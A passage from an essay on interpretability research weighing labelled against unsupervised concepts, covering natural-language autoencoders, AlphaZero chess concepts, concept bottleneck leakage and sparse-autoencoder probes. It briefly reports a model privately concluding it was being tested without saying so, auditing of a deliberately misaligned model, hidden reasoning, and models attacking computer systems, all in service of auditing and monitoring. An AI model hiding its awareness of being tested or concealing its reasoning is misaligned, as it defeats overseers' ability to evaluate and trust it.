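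*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) is the best example. Its method, introduced earlier, describes a vector in ordinary sentences without a list of concepts. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had concluded that it was being tested but didn't mention it. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

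A sceptic could point out that this wasn't a complete surprise. Neel Nanda recounts in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic had already studied the same behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so auditors could have listed it in advance. Simpler methods may also find the same problems. Marks mentions an "auditing game" in which teams had to work out what was wrong with a model, and searching by meaning proved a good baseline.

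Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a partial reply. On an automated benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than the baselines, and they could succeed without seeing the model's training data. This matters for outside auditors, who may not have that data.

Labels restrict what an audit can find, but it's unclear how much of an audit's value comes from discovering unanticipated problems. Marks guesses that such discoveries account for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability research, and thinks researchers at Google DeepMind would put the figure much higher.

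### Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero

The most ambitious argument is that a network that outperforms people may have concepts they lack and therefore can't label. Chess is a good place to test this because programs play far better than people and it's relatively easy to check whether a move is good.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, later published in *PNAS*), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from the network and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

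Nobody labelled chess concepts for AlphaZero, so it counts as unsupervised in the sense used here. But it learned from the results of its games, which pushed it towards whatever helps it win. The study therefore can't show that a network would learn such concepts without any measure of success.

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that explain AlphaZero's plans. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the continuation that the search chose with worse ones that it rejected. They then looked for a direction v that solves

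minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step,

where z⁺ is the network's vector for a position in the chosen continuation and z⁻ is its vector for the matching position in a rejected one. If these are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction (1, 0) works because it gives 3 and 1. The sum keeps v simple, much as the L1 penalty keeps a sparse autoencoder's activations sparse. Taken literally, a vector of zeros would also satisfy every condition, so a working version has to require some minimum difference. When the plan is to prevent something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

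The researchers first tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. On new positions, the directions ranked examples correctly 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces were on the board, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for concepts from the chess program Stockfish. About ten examples were often enough for the piece concepts, so getting labels was not the main difficulty for concepts people already knew.

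The search for new concepts produced far too many candidates, so they used two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on examples of the concept, and tested it on others. It improved more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
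- **Novelty.** They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if the vectors from AlphaZero's games could rebuild it more accurately. This removed 27.1% of what was left.

Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both tests. "Novel" has a limited meaning here, because both sets of vectors come from AlphaZero's network. A concept can pass if it rarely appears in human games, even if strong players know it and choose not to use it.

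### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

The four grandmasters were among the best players in the world, three of them with ratings between 2700 and 2800. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these scores:

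| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four improved, and their combined total rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. A chi-squared test on these totals gives a p-value of about 0.02, but it treats the puzzles as independent, which they weren't.

The bigger problem is that the experiment with grandmasters had no control group. When Schut and colleagues taught the concepts to another network, they compared the result with training on random positions, but they didn't do this with the grandmasters. The grandmasters may have improved because they got used to AlphaZero's style or because the second set of puzzles was easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty.

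The puzzles better show what the grandmasters may have learned. In one, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. In one continuation, this weakness makes it worth giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, then two of four new ones after studying AlphaZero's play. For another concept, which involved valuing space over material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in another puzzle afterwards.

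Schut and colleagues accept that provoking pawn weaknesses with a bishop is an old idea. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position, because it never learned rules of thumb such as getting the king to safety early. If so, the network combines and weighs familiar concepts in new ways, which is a weaker claim than saying it has concepts that people lack. These new combinations are still useful to a grandmaster, but less so to somebody who wants symbols, because they have no names and people learned them only from examples.

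### A prediction from materials science

In a 2019 *Nature* paper on materials science, Vahe Tshitoyan, Anubhav Jain and colleagues trained word vectors on about 3.3 million scientific abstracts, solely by predicting neighbouring words. They then ranked materials by how similar their vectors were to the one for "thermoelectric", the term for materials that turn temperature differences into electricity. Some high-ranking materials had never been described as thermoelectric in the abstracts, so later research could check whether they were.

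To check these predictions, they repeated the ranking using only the abstracts available up to various past years. On average, the top 50 candidates were eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years. One of them, CuGaTe₂, would have ranked in the top five in 2008, four years before researchers reported that it was a good thermoelectric.

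This is a real discovery from unlabelled text, and the training didn't depend on any measure of success like winning at chess. But people already had the concept "thermoelectric", and the vectors contained information about which other materials belonged to it. The case is therefore better evidence that unsupervised representations can help find new members of a human concept than that they contain new concepts.

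### What labelled concepts leave out

How much researchers lose by giving up labels depends on how much labels guarantee. Alshami and colleagues tested six kinds of supervised concept bottleneck model and found that labels guarantee less than the models' accuracy suggests.

The main problem is information leakage, in which a concept's output contains information about the answer beyond the concept itself. Suppose a model has to recognise four species of bird, two of which have striped wings. Its score for "striped wings" could be 0.90 for one striped species and 0.99 for the other, and 0.01 and 0.10 for the two plain ones. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the model is always right about whether the wings are striped. But each species has a different score, so the final classifier can also use the exact score to identify the species.

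Alshami and colleagues measure leakage for each concept as

leakage = max(0, I(c, y)/H(y) − I(c*, y)/H(y))

where y is the class, c is the model's output for the concept and c* is the true label. H(y) is the uncertainty about the class, and I is how much of it the concept removes. In the example, H(y) is 2 bits. The true label removes 1 bit and the model's output removes both, so the leakage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The score looks at one concept at a time, so it can miss information spread over several concepts.

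"Soft" models, which pass on graded values or longer vectors, leaked information. "Hard" models, which pass on only a yes or no for each concept, leaked almost none. Their accuracy on the final task shows why people still use soft ones:

| Accuracy on the final task (%) | Birds (CUB) | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hard models | 72–73 | 9–10 | 52–70 |
| Three soft models | 70–74 | 71–75 | 80–83 |
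| Ordinary network | 73 | 77 | 89 |

On PartImageNet, a classifier given the true concept labels was right only about 12% of the time, because 40 coarse concepts can't distinguish 158 classes. The soft models predicted the concepts with 98% to 99% accuracy and the classes with 71% to 75% accuracy. At least 59 points of the class accuracy must therefore come from something other than the labelled concepts.

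Leakage also makes expert corrections, like the radiologist's about a bone spur, less reliable. In the bird example, someone who confirms that a bird has stripes by raising 0.90 to 1 could change the predicted species.

Labelled concepts may also respond to the wrong part of the picture. Alshami and colleagues measured how much of the evidence for a concept came from the region people marked for it. With their main method for locating evidence, the share was 26% to 40% for birds and 6% to 7% for Pascal-Part. The Pascal-Part figure is hard to interpret without knowing how big the parts are, since evidence spread evenly over the picture would score 5% for a part that covers 5% of it. The results also depend on the method, since another one gave 53% to 68% for birds.

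In synthetic pictures of birds with one attribute swapped for another, the models detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which was below chance. They seem to have memorised which attributes go with which species. Species-wide labels encourage this because they mark an attribute as present even in pictures where it isn't visible.

### Concept bottlenecks without labels

The same benchmark includes five concept bottleneck models trained without concept labels. Three of them use sparse autoencoders. Most of the five depended on a small number of concepts, and removing a few of these sharply lowered their accuracy.

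But their concepts were often inconsistent. Alshami and colleagues compared the parts of different pictures that activated the same concept and found low similarity for all five models, especially when the relevant parts were small. The two models that use Matryoshka sparse autoencoders did best on average.

These two also did best on a test for concepts with several meanings. For each concept, the test takes the 15 pictures that activate it most, represents the relevant regions as vectors, and checks whether the vectors split into separate clusters. But the same two models were among the worst on an older measure, in which a vision-language model describes each region in words. People's judgements agreed somewhat better with the clustering test. So we can't say which method produces the clearest concepts without choosing a measure.

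The benchmark's score for distinct directions can't rule out duplicates, so the high scores of all three models with sparse autoencoders mean very little. A direction's score is 1 minus its average positive similarity to all the others. In a dictionary of 8,000 directions, if every direction had one exact copy and was perpendicular to the rest, the score would still be 0.9999.

We also can't use the benchmark to measure how much is lost by giving up labels, because it mostly uses different measures for models with and without them. Leakage, for example, is measured by comparing a concept with its true label, and an unsupervised concept has no true label. Models without labels are therefore not tested for leakage, which doesn't mean they are free of it.

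### Sparse autoencoders and labelled probes

Probes allow a more direct comparison. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns from labelled examples to detect a concept in a network's vectors. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that weren't in the training data. They had hoped a classifier built on a few meaningful latents would cope better with unfamiliar requests, but it did worse than an ordinary linear probe, which also took little compute. The team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of this result.

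Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* under four difficult conditions, including few examples, very unequal classes and wrong labels. Classifiers built on latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression in every condition, on average across the datasets. The two lead researchers describe these results in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* as "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones. Sparse autoencoders had also looked promising for finding misleading correlations and faults in datasets, but simple alternatives did about as well.

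This is strong evidence that someone with labels for a concept should train a probe. It's weaker evidence against unsupervised concepts in general, because people chose the concept being tested and trained the probe on examples of it. A sparse autoencoder also loses some information when it rebuilds a vector, so a classifier that uses only its latents is at a disadvantage. Marks argues that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not produce better classifiers.

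A commenter in the same discussion made a related point. Suppose a model has its own concept that matches what people call harmful intent in 98% of cases. A probe trained on people's labels would be better at detecting harmful intent, but a latent for the model's own concept might be better at predicting what the model will do. A fairer test would check whether latents predict when the model refuses a request.

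One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests that the autoencoders hadn't found the right concepts. The researcher added that the team also changed direction because several other applications had failed. I find the argument about the gap fairly convincing, since I would expect a language model trained to refuse requests to have a concept of harmful intent.

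Later work hasn't changed these conclusions much. In the 2026 tests of HARP, sparse autoencoders were again poor at detecting concepts. By December 2025, DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to solving particular safety problems, as it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda's talk describes a case where subtracting a model's vectors on one prompt from its vectors on another worked better than aiming for a nearly complete understanding. Choosing two prompts that differ in one respect is much like labelling two examples, so this case also supports using labels where they are easy to get.

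### From lists of concepts to sentences

A year after DeepMind, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on breaking networks down into interpretable components and explaining how they interact. It now prioritizes research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but that translating its internal activity into text works well enough for Anthropic to use in monitoring. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

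Researchers give up labels partly because they need answers soon. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may reveal less. Investigators also need to find out why models have done things like attacking real computer systems, and a description in plain English is more useful for this than a dictionary of 32,768 latents. Giving up labels is a judgement about which research will produce useful results soon, and it doesn't show that networks lack discrete concepts.

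In one sense, a description in words is already symbolic. Words are discrete, they recur, and grammar combines them, so nobody has to choose a number of clusters or a threshold. But the descriptions don't come from a fixed list, so a reasoning program can't determine whether two similar ones stand for the same concept, as with HARP's "fisheries" and "fishing policy".

Text also depends on the vocabulary people already have. That's no problem when the only difficulty with labels is that they're expensive, or when auditors are looking for a behaviour they would recognise. It's a bigger limitation for concepts like AlphaZero's, which have no names and which grandmasters had to learn from examples.

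Discrete concepts still appear in Anthropic's own work. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the "J-lens", a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The new version sorts each layer's vectors into clusters that aren't meant to be concepts, mostly to discard the clusters that give poor readings.

Researchers who study neurons, such as Cammarata, are more optimistic about finding a fixed list. Shone and Dunlap found that what a neuron adds to the output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If that holds up, one set of names could cover most of a network. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact.
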